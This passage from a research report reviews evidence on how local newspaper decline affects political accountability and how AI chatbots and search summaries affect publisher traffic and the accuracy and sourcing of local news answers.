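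Parkersburg may not have been unique. Newspapers earned about 60% of their revenue from advertising, and a 2012 study by Gurun and Butler, cited by Heese and colleagues, found that local papers slanted their coverage in favor of local companies. Critical stories about a company can also upset readers who work there, and a small newsroom may have nobody with time to investigate.

Heese and colleagues present their results as evidence against this view of local papers, but Shapira and Zingales cite the same study in support of their account. The findings are compatible if newspapers discourage routine violations at most companies but fail when one company dominates the town. Heese and colleagues did find a larger effect at bigger companies and at those that local papers covered more, but a large national company may have only a small site in a given county. They did not test whether the effect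 disappears where one employer pays for much of the advertising. DuPont is also a single case, so it can show how a local press fails but not how often. Shapira and Zingales chose it because a well-established company that cares about its reputation should be among the least likely to commit serious misconduct.

### Measuring the effect of coverage alone

A closure ends a newspaper's reporting, its advertising and its readers' habits all at once. In *Press Coverage and Political Accountability*, Snyder and Strömberg (2008; final version 2010) found a way to study political coverage while newspapers stayed open.

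They started from the fact that newspapers write more about a member of the House of Representatives when more of their readers live in that member's district. Newspaper markets form around cities, while district boundaries depend on population counts, court rulings and party politics. How well the two fit is largely an accident. The researchers called this fit congruence and calculated it for each county by adding up, across all the newspapers sold there:

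newspaper's share of sales in the county × share of its readers who live in the district

In northwestern Missouri, for example, 93% of the St. Joseph News-Press's readers lived in the local congressional district, compared with 18% of the Kansas City Star's. Imagine a county in that district where the News-Press has 70% of newspaper sales and the Star has 30%. Its congruence is

0.7 × 0.93 + 0.3 × 0.18 = 0.705

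If the sales were reversed, it would be 0.405. Residents would have the same representative and could read newspapers just as often, but their papers would have less reason to cover that representative.

In a sample of 161 newspapers from 1991 to 2002, a paper whose readers all lived in a representative's district published about 50 more articles a year about that representative than a paper with no readers there. A typical paper published about 100 such articles a year.

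Snyder and Strömberg then compared counties within the same district in the same year, which rules out differences between politicians as an explanation. They also compared the same county before and after its district boundaries moved. Redistricting in 1992 improved the fit between districts and newspapers' sales areas in 1,376 counties and worsened it in 1,532, but gave newspapers no reason to change where they sold. Both comparisons are stronger than contrasting places with good and bad newspapers, because residents of those places may differ in how much they care about politics.

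### Voter knowledge and representatives' effort

In national surveys, 31% of respondents could name at least one House candidate in their district. Going from zero to full congruence raised that share by about 28 percentage points, roughly as much as going from a grade-school education to some college. Real districts differed less, with a standard deviation of 0.24, which corresponds to about 7 points.

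Better coverage did not significantly improve people's ability to recognize the incumbent's name on a list, but 92% could already do that. It also did not affect whether they could name a senator or knew which party controlled the House, as one would expect if the effect came from articles about the local representative rather than from greater interest in politics generally. The fit between districts and television markets had no significant effect on whether people could name a candidate, probably because local television rarely covered House members.

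Representatives also worked harder when local papers covered them. They testified at congressional hearings about 46% more often with full congruence than with none, or 1.5 more times per two-year Congress. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat from a well-covered district, testified 14 times in 1994, mostly to the committee that allocates federal money. The local press reported both the projects he had won and his unpopular vote for a crime bill that banned assault weapons, and he lost his seat that year.

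The gap between how Democrats and Republicans voted was about 25% smaller in fully congruent districts, which suggests that coverage made representatives pay more attention to their own voters. The evidence on committee choice was weaker. Members from well-covered districts seemed less likely to join broad policy committees, but Snyder and Strömberg found no reliable effect on whether they joined committees that could direct money to their districts. Their evidence on representatives' behavior is less reliable than their evidence on voter knowledge, because they could not compare counties that shared a representative.

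Federal spending per person was about 10% (roughly $270 a year) higher in fully congruent counties. When the researchers looked only at changes after redistricting, the estimate fell to between 3% and 5% and was at best weakly significant. They suggest that spending responds slowly because much of it was approved years earlier. It is unclear whether the extra money benefited the country as a whole, since some of it may have gone to well-covered places instead of others.

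The comparisons within districts are especially useful for separating exposure loss from production loss. Two counties with the same representative can get different amounts of news about that person because their residents read different papers. Much of the reporting exists, but residents of one county are less likely to see it. Those residents were less likely to know the candidates' names, and their county received less federal money. This suggests that exposure loss does harm even when the reporting continues.

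Some Americans live in a television market centered on another state, so their local stations give little coverage to their own governor and senators. Moskowitz (2021), in *Local News, Information, and the Nationalization of U.S. Elections*, found that people whose local stations were in their own state knew more about these politicians and were substantially more likely to split their votes between parties. Coverage of the governor existed in both cases, but many people in out-of-state markets could not easily watch it.

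### When papers cut their coverage

Hayes and Lawless (2018), in *The Decline of Local News and Its Effects*, followed the same people as campaign coverage changed. They collected more than 10,000 stories about House races in 2010 and 2014 from the largest newspaper in each district, then matched them to surveys of 9,500 people who answered in both years.

An increase of 14 stories in the month before the election, which is one standard deviation, raised the chance that someone could:

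- place the Democratic candidate to the left of the Republican, by 3.9 percentage points
- state which candidate they would vote for, by 1.7 points
- rate their incumbent, by 0.5 points

The average race lost only 2.5 stories between 2010 and 2014. If the effects are proportional, that fall lowered the same chances by about 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 percentage points. Coverage fell partly because fewer races were competitive in 2014; among safe seats, the average went from 9.6 stories to 8.9. The evidence that coverage matters is fairly good, because following the same people over time rules out many differences between voters as an explanation. But the damage over those four years was very small.

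Hayes described the pair's earlier study, which covered all 435 districts in 2010, in Good Authority, a political science publication. A difference of 26 stories was associated with a difference of about two percentage points in how likely people were to identify a candidate's ideology. The pattern held whether or not voters followed politics closely, probably because even those who did had few other sources on House races.

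Newspapers have also cut their coverage of political misconduct. In *The Local News Crisis and Political Scandal*, Hayes studied state and congressional scandals from 1990 to 2022 and found that scandals now get about a quarter of the newspaper coverage they once did. He links the decline directly to shrinking newsrooms, which makes it evidence of production loss in one of the areas where a watchdog matters most.

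### Turnout and local races

Waldman (2026) told a Senate committee in *Written Testimony of Steven Waldman, President of Rebuild Local News* that communities with less local news have lower voting rates. The better studies mostly find a relationship in the same direction, but a small one.

In *The Effect of Newspaper Entry and Exit on Electoral Politics* (2011), Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson used the timing of newspaper openings and closures between 1869 and 1928 to estimate that one additional daily raised turnout by about 0.3 percentage points. Most of the effect came from the first paper in a market. Later data, up to 2004, suggest that the effect on turnout in presidential elections faded after radio and television arrived, while the effect in congressional elections remained similar. They found no evidence that partisan newspapers changed the parties' vote shares.

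Snyder and Strömberg also found little effect on turnout. Full congruence raised participation in House elections by 0.8 percentage points after adjusting for presidential turnout, but the estimate was not significant when they relied on redistricting alone.

The Cincinnati Post closed at the end of 2007, on a date set 30 years earlier in an agreement with its larger rival, the Enquirer. The closure is a useful test because its timing had nothing to do with that year's local economy or politics. Schulhofer-Wohl and Garrido (2011), in *Do Newspapers Matter?*, studied the Kentucky suburbs where the Post had been strongest. After the closure, fewer people ran for municipal office, incumbents became more likely to win, and turnout and campaign spending fell. Turnout stayed lower through 2010, but the other effects faded. The Post sold only 27,000 copies by the end, and the Enquirer increased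 its coverage of those suburbs for at least a while, so some residents may not have read reporting that was still available. The estimates are imprecise, and one closure cannot establish what usually happens.

Staff cuts may make elections less competitive even when a newspaper survives. In *Political Consequences of the Endangered Local Watchdog*, Rubado and Jennings (2020) matched 11 California newspapers to the cities they covered and found that mayoral races were significantly less competitive where papers had cut their newsrooms most sharply. They found only suggestive evidence that turnout also fell. With so few newspapers, a local decline that hurt both the paper and political life could easily distort the result. Rubado and Jennings also saw no evidence that blogs and small online outlets had replaced reporters who attended meetings and knew city officials.

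A doctoral dissertation by Ewing (2025) examines newspapers that stay open but are bought by investment firms. After the purchases, the papers published less about local politics and more about national politics and sports. Residents' political knowledge fell, and so did turnout in local elections.

Some widely repeated examples are much weaker evidence. Rebuild Local News' *Research on Local News* cites Boise, Idaho, where the share of newspaper space given to the mayor and turnout in mayoral elections both fell by about 54% between 2001 and 2011. This compares only two elections in one city, and a dull race could have reduced both coverage and turnout.

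For exposure loss in local politics, the most relevant recent work is the study of Florida's public notices by Munevar, Nakhmurina and Samuels.

### Oversight functions compared

A closure causes both production loss and exposure loss, so the last column of the table is partly a judgment about how each kind of oversight works. A prosecutor or regulator can act on an article that hardly anyone else reads, but voters need to see the article for it to inform them.

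| Function | Outcome measured | Effect size | Strength of design | Reports made or read? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraining public borrowing costs | Municipal bond yields (Gao and colleagues) | 5.5 basis points higher after a closure | Fairly strong | Mostly made; a few investors can act on them |
| Deterring corruption | Federal cases (Matherly and Greenwood) | 7.3% more after a major daily closes | Moderate; more cases could mean more crime or more detection | Mostly made, if officials fear investigation |
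| Restraining companies | Federal penalties (Heese and colleagues) | About one-sixth more facilities fined, converted from the matched comparison | Moderate to fairly strong; 33 closures | Made for regulators to act; read for reputation to suffer |
| Informing voters | Naming a House candidate (Snyder and Strömberg) | 28 points from zero to full congruence | Strong | Read |
| Informing voters | Placing candidates' ideology (Hayes and Lawless) | 3.9 points per 14 stories | Fairly strong | Both |
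| Motivating representatives | Testimony at hearings (Snyder and Strömberg) | 46% more from zero to full congruence | Moderate | Both; members must expect voters to see the coverage |
| Winning federal money | Spending per person (Snyder and Strömberg) | 10%, or 3–5% using redistricting alone | Moderate | Mostly read |
| Encouraging voting | Turnout (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson) | 0.3 points per additional daily | Strong, but the estimate covers 1869 to 1928 | Mostly read |
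| Keeping local races competitive | Candidates and incumbents' success (Schulhofer-Wohl and Garrido) | Fewer candidates and more incumbent wins, both fading | Good timing, but one closure and imprecise estimates | Both |
| Keeping local races competitive | Competition for mayor (Rubado and Jennings) | Significantly lower after sharp staff cuts | Weak; 11 newspapers | Mostly made |

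## How many people get local news through AI, and what does that cost publishers?

About one in ten people use AI chatbots for news in a given week, and local news is a tiny part of what people ask chatbots about. AI search summaries reach many more people. In the best experiment so far, they cut clicks to other websites by almost 40% on the searches where they appeared. Visits to American local newspapers' websites have halved in four years, but AI probably accounts for less than half of that fall. Most newspaper job losses came before these AI tools.

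### Who uses chatbots for news

The share of people worldwide who use an AI chatbot for news each week rose from 7% to 10% in a year, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). The growth came largely from parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America, and southern and eastern Europe, so the worldwide figure is a poor guide to use in the United States. Only 1% of respondents called AI their main source of news.

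Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* reports an August 2025 survey of 5,153 U.S. adults. When asked how often they got news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT or Gemini, 2% answered often, 7% sometimes, 16% rarely and 75% never. Summaries usually cite the 9% who get news this way at least sometimes, but the share is 25% if "rarely" counts. The survey is more than a year old.

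Both surveys asked about news in general, so the share who use chatbots for local news is presumably lower. The people most likely to use chatbots for news already follow it closely. In the Reuters Institute's data, 18% of the heaviest news consumers used them for news, compared with 7% of people who got news once a day. People who stopped following local affairs when their paper closed are therefore not especially likely to get news from chatbots.

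ChatGPT receives about 1 million prompts a week about local news, according to OpenAI's *A Different Path on Local News*, published in early 2026. OpenAI does not say whether they all came from the United States, though its examples are American. In July 2025 the company told Axios that Americans sent about 330 million prompts a day, or 2.3 billion a week. If both numbers are right, roughly one American prompt in 2,300 was about local news.

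Most of the prompts concerned community events and local businesses, crime and emergencies, or legislation, courts and public policy. Questions about courts and policy come closest to accountability reporting. The share of prompts about weather, disasters and school closures more than quadrupled after Winter Storm Fern arrived on January 17. OpenAI published the figure when it announced that it would fund more of Axios's local newsletters, so it had a reason to emphasize demand.

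Chatbots send few readers back to publishers. In a Reuters Institute survey across 27 countries, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, and 4% of all respondents said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original story. That is nearly half of the people who used chatbots for news, though people may overstate how often they click. Tobitt (2026) reported in *Traffic to 10 biggest US news websites down a third* that generative AI supplied 0.4% of visits to the 50 biggest US news websites in July 2026.

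### Search summaries reach people who avoid chatbots

People who never open a chatbot can still get AI answers through Google, which began showing AI Overviews to all American users in May 2024. Search is a common source of local news in places without a newspaper. beSpacific's *With no local news, those in news deserts turn to social media* cites a Medill survey in which 35% of news desert residents used search engines for local news every day, compared with 42% who used social media groups and 41% who used local television.

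Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 for *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*. About six in ten came across an AI search summary that month, according to Thubron's *Google's AI Overviews cut link clicks by almost 50%*. That is several times the share who get news from chatbots, although many of the searches would have had nothing to do with news.

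AI Overviews appeared on 18% of the searches in that study. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) found them on 42% of searches in January and February 2026. The two studies covered different groups of people, so growth does not explain the whole gap.

The share for local news could be lower. Google turns AI Overviews off for some news searches, especially those about breaking stories, but allows them for background questions on the same subjects, according to the Reuters Institute. Google does not publish its rules for when they appear, as *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) points out. A search for this morning's fire may bring up ordinary links, while a question about why property taxes rose may get an AI answer. If so, Overviews would affect accountability reporting more than breaking news.

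### How summaries change clicks

People in the study by Chapekis and colleagues clicked on a search result in 15% of visits to Google results pages without an AI Overview and 8% of visits to pages with one. They clicked on a source cited in the Overview in about 1% of those visits. Search results on pages with an Overview still got fewer clicks after the researchers adjusted for the wording of the search and each person's habits. But Google may show Overviews mainly for questions that a short answer can settle, and people might not have clicked much after those searches anyway.

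Agarwal and Sen dealt with this problem by choosing at random who would see the Overviews. They recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google on a desktop computer and had them use a browser extension for two weeks. For one group, the extension removed each Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. A control group saw Google as usual. Participants generally did not realize what the researchers were testing.

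On searches that triggered an Overview, people clicked on ordinary results 0.61 times per search when the extension hid it and 0.38 times when they could see it. The reduction is

(0.61 − 0.38) / 0.61 = 38%

The two groups clicked about equally often on searches that triggered no Overview, as expected if the Overviews caused the difference. A June revision put the reduction at 39.8%, according to PPC Land.

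The loss across all searches is smaller because most searches triggered no Overview. If every search would otherwise have produced 0.61 clicks, a 38% loss on 42% of searches is a loss of about 16% overall. The effect was concentrated on searches where the Overview appeared at the top of the page. The experiment covered all kinds of websites and excluded phones, so the figure for a local newspaper could be quite different.

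A third group had to use AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search. Many dropped out or tried to get around the extension. Those who stayed clicked through to publishers much less than the control group, but they may have been unusually keen on AI.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, compared search visits to about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with visits to the same articles in German and French, whose readers mostly lived in countries that did not yet have Overviews by default. After May 2024, visits to the English articles fell by about 5% relative to the others. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so if the whole drop came from there, American search visits fell by 12% to 14%, close to the roughly 16% found in the experiment.

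The marketing research firm SparkToro found that as many as 68% of American Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to another website. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites this figure as a sign of what AI is doing to publishers. But the figure can't measure the effect of AI, because it includes searches that never needed a click, such as checking a spelling.

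### Google's reply

Google denies that Overviews take traffic away from websites. It argues that they make searching easier, which could lead people to search more, and that the clicks websites do receive are of higher quality. There is some precedent for this in Spain, where publishers lost visits when Google News, which had been sending them readers, became unavailable. Some sites may also benefit from Overviews. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study which found that activity rose in communities on Reddit, one of the sources Overviews cite most often.

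The experiment contradicts Google on both points. People who saw Overviews did not search more often. When they clicked, they spent no longer on the site and were just as likely to leave it quickly, Agarwal and Sen wrote in ProMarket. People who saw Overviews also rated their search experience no better than people without them did. Only about 8% of all clicks were on links inside the Overviews.

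A lost click does not always mean exposure loss, because someone who reads an accurate summary of a council story still learns what the council did. But the publisher loses the visit whether or not the summary is accurate, and that can lead to production loss if the visit would have helped pay for the next story.

### Traffic to local newspapers

Medill's 2026 report found that traffic to local newspapers' websites had fallen by 50%, according to Editor & Publisher's *Medill releases 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026). *米国のニュース砂漠、1年で26郡増加で238郡に 新聞170紙が閉鎖・統合* (久遠, 2026), a Japanese summary of the report, says the fall happened over four years. That period began about two years before Google introduced AI Overviews to all American users.

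It is less clear how much of the fall came from search. The Lenfest Institute's *Everyone's bracing for the search apocalypse. But are we all feeling fine?* (2026) notes that nobody has yet published a separate figure for search visits to American local news. It gives two partial substitutes, one from the web analytics company Chartbeat and one from the Local Media Consortium, an alliance of local publishers.

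| Websites | What fell | Period | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local newspapers (Medill) | All traffic | Four years | 50% |
| 50 biggest US news sites (Tobitt) | All visits | July 2024 to July 2026 | 37% |
| 50 biggest US news sites (Tobitt) | Visits from search | July 2024 to July 2026 | 42% |
| Small publishers (Chartbeat) | Visits from search | Two years | 60% |
| Local Media Consortium members | Visits, apparently from search | Not given | 25% to 50% |

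A rough calculation can set limits on how much of a local paper's traffic loss comes from search. In a poll by the Lenfest Institute and the consulting group Blue Engine Collaborative, two-thirds of newspaper executives put Google's share of their traffic at a third or less. A hypothetical paper whose visits fell from 100 to 50 might now get 17 of those 50, about a third, from search. If its search visits fell by 60%, they dropped from about 42 to 17, and that loss of 25 is half of the total. If they fell by only 25%, the paper lost about 6 search visits, or roughly a tenth of the total loss.

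These numbers come from different groups of publishers and different periods, so the range is only a rough guide. It includes search visits lost for other reasons, such as less interest in the news, so the loss due to AI should be smaller. But people who first find a paper through search may later visit it directly, and the calculation leaves out any of those later visits that AI prevents.

The large national sites show a similar pattern. Tobitt found that search supplied 32% of their visits in July 2024 and 30% two years later, which means visits from everywhere else fell by about 35%. If AI summaries were the main cause of the losses, search visits should have collapsed while other visits held up. July 2024 was also an unusually high starting point, in the middle of a presidential campaign. Compared with July 2023, total visits were down by just over a fifth.

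Some evidence still suggests that AI has hurt search traffic in particular. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) found that search visits to news publishers were stable until May 2024, while direct visits had already declined moderately. ChatGPT had been available for a year and a half by then, which suggests that chatbots alone did little harm to search traffic. The later fall in search visits is consistent with the experimental evidence on AI Overviews.

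Local papers may have some protection. According to the Lenfest Institute, search trends are much better for the topics that local publishers usually cover than for publishers in general. Still, about two-thirds of the executives expect their search visits to fall by at least another 25% within a year, and none expect an increase.

### How lost visits become lost reporters

A visit can earn money through advertising straight away, or later if the visitor subscribes. A simple way to write this is:

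revenue = visits × (advertising per visit + chance of subscribing × value of a subscription)

A hypothetical local news site gets 6 million visits a year and earns 2 cents in advertising from each. One visit in 5,000 leads to a $100 subscription, which adds another 2 cents per visit, so the site earns $240,000 a year. If it loses a quarter of its visits, its annual revenue eventually falls by $60,000, about one reporter's salary, which can lead a small newsroom to cut a job.

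The advertising money disappears at once. Subscription income falls more slowly, because existing subscribers keep paying while fewer new ones replace those who leave. Visits also differ in value, because a resident who reads the paper every week is more likely to subscribe than someone in another state who wanted one fact. If AI summaries mostly replace visits from people far away, the formula overstates the paper's loss.

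Newsletters offer some protection because they reach readers without going through Google. Along with obituaries and coverage of a very long yard sale, they helped some small for-profit news sites gain visitors in 2026 (Benton, 2026, *Newsletters, obits, and the world's longest yard sale*). Such stories can help pay for accountability reporting, though they are not accountability reporting themselves. But newsletters still need new subscribers, some of whom would have found the site through search.

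Despite the fall in visits, digital revenue has so far not fallen at most of the local publishers in one industry survey. McCormick (2026), in *Digital Gold Rush*, reports that digital revenue was up or flat in 2025 for 72% of the publishers surveyed by the Local Media Consortium. Advertising was part of that revenue for 92% of them, and newsletters for 69%. The 72% figure excludes print revenue, and "flat" could still mean a loss after inflation.

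Subscriptions look less healthy. Nearly five times as many respondents as the year before named them a top challenge, according to the Local Media Consortium's *Local Media Industry Looks to Optimize Cross-Platform Ad Growth in 2026* (2026). Fran Wills, the consortium's chief executive, said subscription growth had "plateaued" and AI search was changing traffic patterns. The plateau could be an early sign of the slower loss, but only 15% of consumers in a Medill survey were willing to pay for news, which would limit subscriptions even without AI.

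A fall in search traffic can lead to layoffs, as it did at Business Insider, a national site. Its search visits dropped by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and it cut 21% of its staff, according to the UCLA Anderson Review. But about two of those three years came before AI Overviews reached all American users, so AI summaries can't explain the whole drop.

McClatchy has gone further than other local publishers in giving up on the old business. Keierleber (2026) reports in *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI* that in November 2026, after layoffs earlier in the year, executives told employees that local journalism was no longer a viable business model. The company plans to rebuild itself around AI. This is evidence of how one chain's managers see the future, but it doesn't show that AI search caused the layoffs. Nobody appears to have traced how AI summaries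 affect a local newsroom's revenue and, in turn, its number of reporters.

### Causes older than AI

Newspapers were losing money long before people could ask chatbots about the news, partly because classified advertising had moved to Craigslist. Daily newspaper circulation fell from between 50 and 60 million at the turn of the century to just over 15 million in 2025, according to Fortune (2025). *US newspaper circulations 2026* (Brooker, 2026) found that only one of the 50 largest audited American papers increased its print circulation in the year to March 2026.

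Some of the lost web traffic has other causes. Medill's previous report found a 45% fall, which Fortune's account linked to the end of a pandemic peak in readership and Facebook's retreat from news, as well as to AI search. Facebook's retreat would help explain why visits that didn't come from search fell so much. Pew Research Center's *Local News Fact Sheet* (2026) also found that Americans have paid less attention to local news since 2016. That decline would reduce visits to local news stories regardless of what Google shows above the links.

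Small papers face costs that have little to do with the web. Most of the papers that closed in the year before Medill's 2025 report belonged to small chains or independent owners, and Poynter (2025) listed newsprint costs and weak advertising among the causes. Newsprint prices have risen again since then.

The clearest evidence that AI did not start the decline is that most newspaper jobs had already disappeared by 2024, when Google introduced AI Overviews.

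## What do AI assistants tell people about local affairs?

AI assistants answer most factual questions about major news correctly when they find a page that contains the answer, but they seldom name the newsroom that did the reporting. Researchers know much less about how assistants handle local affairs. The largest audits covered national and international news, and nobody appears to have compared answers about communities with and without a newspaper.

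### From question to answer

If a resident asks an assistant how the school board voted last night on closing an elementary school, the assistant needs to search the web because the vote is too recent to be in its training data. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that turning search off lowered chatbots' accuracy on the day's North American news by 31 to 46 percentage points.

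An assistant that doesn't search may respond that it lacks the information, or it may make something up. *AI News Audit* (Bridgman and Owen, 2026) tested this at McGill University with Canadian stories newer than the models' training data. A cheap ChatGPT model gave a substantive answer about 72% of these stories, and 69% of those answers were inaccurate. One described Calgary's 2024 water crisis, which was caused by a burst water main, as a flash flood. A cheap Claude model gave a substantive answer for only 7% of the stories, and OpenAI's more expensive model did so for 24%.

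When the assistant does search, it turns the question into search terms and gets back a list of pages. The list may lack a local news report because nobody wrote one, because the newspaper's site blocks AI companies, or because the search index missed a small weekly. It may instead contain the school district's press release, an agenda from before the meeting, or a story about another district with a similar name.

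The assistant then has to choose which pages to rely on. Suzgun and colleagues asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions over 14 days in February 2026, drawn from stories the BBC had just published. They used AI models to sort the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 39% of them, the chatbot had found nothing useful. In another 33%, it had answered from a page on the right topic but with different details. Only 3% came from misreading the right page. The searches that found nothing useful tended to involve very local details and specific names.

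In the school board case, the assistant might find last month's story about a preliminary vote, repeat the result accurately, and wrongly present it as last night's.

Next, the assistant condenses what it found. An article might report a 4–3 vote and also reveal that the board relied on an outdated enrollment forecast. An answer that gives only the vote leaves out the accountability reporting, even though the assistant used the article. Finally, the assistant can credit the newspaper by name, with a link, with both or not at all.

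### Links without names

In one of two tests of whether AI models credit news sources, Bridgman and Owen asked models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI about 2,267 Canadian news stories with web search turned off. When a story was older than a model's training cutoff, the answer showed at least partial knowledge of it 74% of the time. Of those answers, 92% gave no source, not even a vague mention of Canadian media.

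A model answering from its training data has not retrieved a page it could cite, and its information about the event may have come from a wire service or Wikipedia. The 92% figure therefore does not count sources that models retrieved but did not cite. Still, the reader gets the facts with no sign that a journalist gathered them.

The models mentioned news outlets much more often when they didn't have the answer. Of all answers about these older stories, 82% gave no source. Together, the two percentages imply that the models mentioned an outlet in nearly half of the answers where they showed no knowledge of the event. Mostly, they suggested checking a large national outlet such as the CBC.

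In their second test, which is closer to what people see, Bridgman and Owen turned search on and asked about the subjects of 140 articles from February 2026. They asked general questions, such as what was happening with suburban malls and condo development around Toronto, and didn't mention the article or its publisher. They counted an answer as covering an article if it included some of the article's specific events, people or findings.

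| Assistant | Answers covering the article's own reporting | Answers linking to a Canadian news site |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 81% | 69% |
| Claude | 72% | 66% |
| Grok | 59% | 45% |
| ChatGPT | 54% | 29% |

Overall, 52% of answers linked to a Canadian news site and 28% named a Canadian source in the text. The 28% counts any Canadian source, so it overstates how often the assistants credited the outlet that had published the article, which they named in only 1% to 16% of answers, depending on the assistant. Links let readers reach the source, but few click them, and a resident who never sees the paper's name is unlikely to subscribe to it.

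Bridgman and Owen argue that assistants leave out outlets' names by design, because the share of answers naming the outlet rose to between 74% and 97% when users asked for sources. But those questions also named the outlet, so an assistant could score well by repeating that name, and a resident who has never heard of the local weekly couldn't ask that way.

In one check, the consumer version of Claude gave facts that the Toronto Star had reported about a canceled condo project at a local mall. The answer credited them to Toronto Life, which had a free version of the story. It did not mention the Star, which had paid for the reporting.

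The audit does not measure local coverage. Its 2,267 stories came only from national outlets, and Bridgman and Owen picked the most prominent ones each day. The 140 articles came from seven outlets, most of them national. The Toronto Star and the Montreal Gazette were the closest to local papers. In the first test, models almost never mentioned Postmedia's regional papers in Calgary, Edmonton, Ottawa and Vancouver, but the CBC is an obvious source for a big national story. The audit doesn't show whether an assistant would overlook the Calgary paper when someone asks about a Calgary council vote.

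Assistants can also find free versions of paywalled national stories more easily than local ones. They covered nearly as large a share of paywalled articles (64%) as of free ones (70%), mostly because other outlets had reported the same stories. When only one weekly covers a school board vote, the assistant has no free version to use. If the paywall keeps the assistant out, a resident who asks about the vote may get no answer, or one based on the board's own account. If the assistant gets past the paywall, as some of the citation records suggest can happen, the weekly loses control of the reporting it sells.

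Bridgman and Owen's counts of names and links, which they made by matching text, are firmer than their coverage figures, which rely on an AI model to judge whether an answer covered an article. Claude, one of the assistants tested, also helped with the study's design, analysis and writing, although the two researchers checked its work.

### Which outlets assistants cite

In *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, Yang (2025) analyzed 366,087 citations from about 24,000 conversations between March and May 2025. The conversations came from a public testing site where users compared answers from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity models. Only 9% of the citations were to news outlets.

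OpenAI's models concentrated their news citations the most. The top 20 outlets received 67.3% of them, compared with 31.9% for Google's models and 28.5% for Perplexity's. Reuters received 22.8% of the news citations from OpenAI's models, and the Associated Press received 12.2%.

No American local newspaper appears in any of the three top-20 lists. Most of the questions were about subjects such as technology, sports and entertainment, so this doesn't prove that the models ignore local papers. Axios received 6.7% of the news citations from OpenAI's models, and a few of those may have gone to the local newsletters that OpenAI helps to fund. Yang counted whole websites, so the data can't separate those newsletters from the rest of Axios.

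In 1,534 comparisons of AI answers where both cited news, users showed no significant preference for answers that cited higher-quality outlets, though they did prefer longer answers. An assistant that cites a weaker source instead of the local paper may therefore lose few users.

Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025) compared three models with Google News in *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*. They asked all four for the latest news on 24 major topics, such as the Gaza war and US tariffs, every day for a week in May 2025. Google News showed an average of 19.8 different outlets per topic, compared with 11.1 for GPT-4o-Mini and 13.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Gemini 2.0 Flash showed 15.2, which was not significantly different from Google News. The audit did not cover local or regional news.

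They also found that Claude was more likely than Google News to show official sites, including those of the White House and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. This matters more for local oversight than the number of outlets, because the official source on a local question would often be the institution that a reporter is supposed to be watching. A school district's minutes should record a vote correctly, but the district has little reason to publicize its own mistakes. In Bell, the official ballot text never mentioned salaries.

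Publishers' own decisions also affect what assistants cite. The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR, 2026), a British think tank, found that the BBC was missing from ChatGPT's and Gemini's answers. It also warned that AI tools may exclude outlets that block access, and that their choice of sources can change overnight. The BBC restricts AI companies' access to its site, which probably explains why Claude never cited it in the test by Suzgun and colleagues. Every question in that test came from a BBC story, but Claude still answered 90.4% of them correctly because other sites had the same facts.

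The public loses little information when a national broadcaster blocks AI companies, but if the only newspaper in a county blocks them, its reporting could disappear from AI assistants' answers altogether.

### Two very different accuracy figures

In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC reported that 45% of AI answers about the news had a significant problem. A few months later, the four best chatbots in the study by Suzgun and colleagues answered more than 90% of questions correctly. Both figures can be true because they measure different things.

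| | EBU and BBC | Suzgun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published October 2025 | Tested February 2026 |
| Questions | Open questions about major news | Multiple-choice questions about one detail in a BBC story |
| Grading | By journalists | Automatic |
| Failure | A significant problem with accuracy, sourcing, context or opinion | The wrong option |
| Main result | 45% of answers had a significant problem | Four best chatbots scored 90.4% to 95.6% |

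Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries reviewed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity for the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). The German broadcaster DW reported a total of 3,000 answers and gave "What is the Ukraine minerals deal?" as an example question.

Sourcing problems accounted for a large part of the 45%. The EBU found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31% of answers, and major accuracy problems in 20%. An answer could therefore fail on sourcing even if every fact in it was right, whereas a chatbot could get full marks on the multiple-choice test without citing anything.

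Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, which raised the EBU's average considerably. If each assistant gave a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%. Gemini's main weakness was sourcing. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, 72% of Gemini's answers had significant sourcing problems, compared with less than 25% for each of the others. Yet Gemini 3 Flash came first in the multiple-choice test. It was a newer version of Gemini, and the test did not assess sourcing.

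Multiple-choice questions are easier, too, because the right answer is on the screen. On one day in April 2026, Suzgun and colleagues asked the same questions with and without the options. Average accuracy fell from 87% with the options to about 70% without them. Roughly 30% of the open answers were therefore wrong, compared with the 20% of answers in which the EBU found major accuracy problems. The comparison is rough, since Suzgun and colleagues asked for precise details and included an old, weak model. Still, the newer study does not give a clearly better picture of the assistants' accuracy.

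Assistants have also improved. ASIS International reports that the share of answers with significant problems in the BBC's own tests fell from 51% in February 2025 to 37% in the EBU study. Newer models have since replaced those tested, so neither figure describes current assistants.

Even the less flattering figures may overstate how well chatbots handle local affairs. Suzgun and colleagues call the BBC a favorable case because search engines index it well. The chatbots did worst on questions from BBC Hindi, answering 79% correctly, compared with 89% to 91% for the other five services. They often failed on village-level incidents and local administrative details. They also tended to find English pages instead of Hindi ones. For example, BBC Hindi reported that Indians made up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but chatbots answered 10% to 12%, based on English pages.

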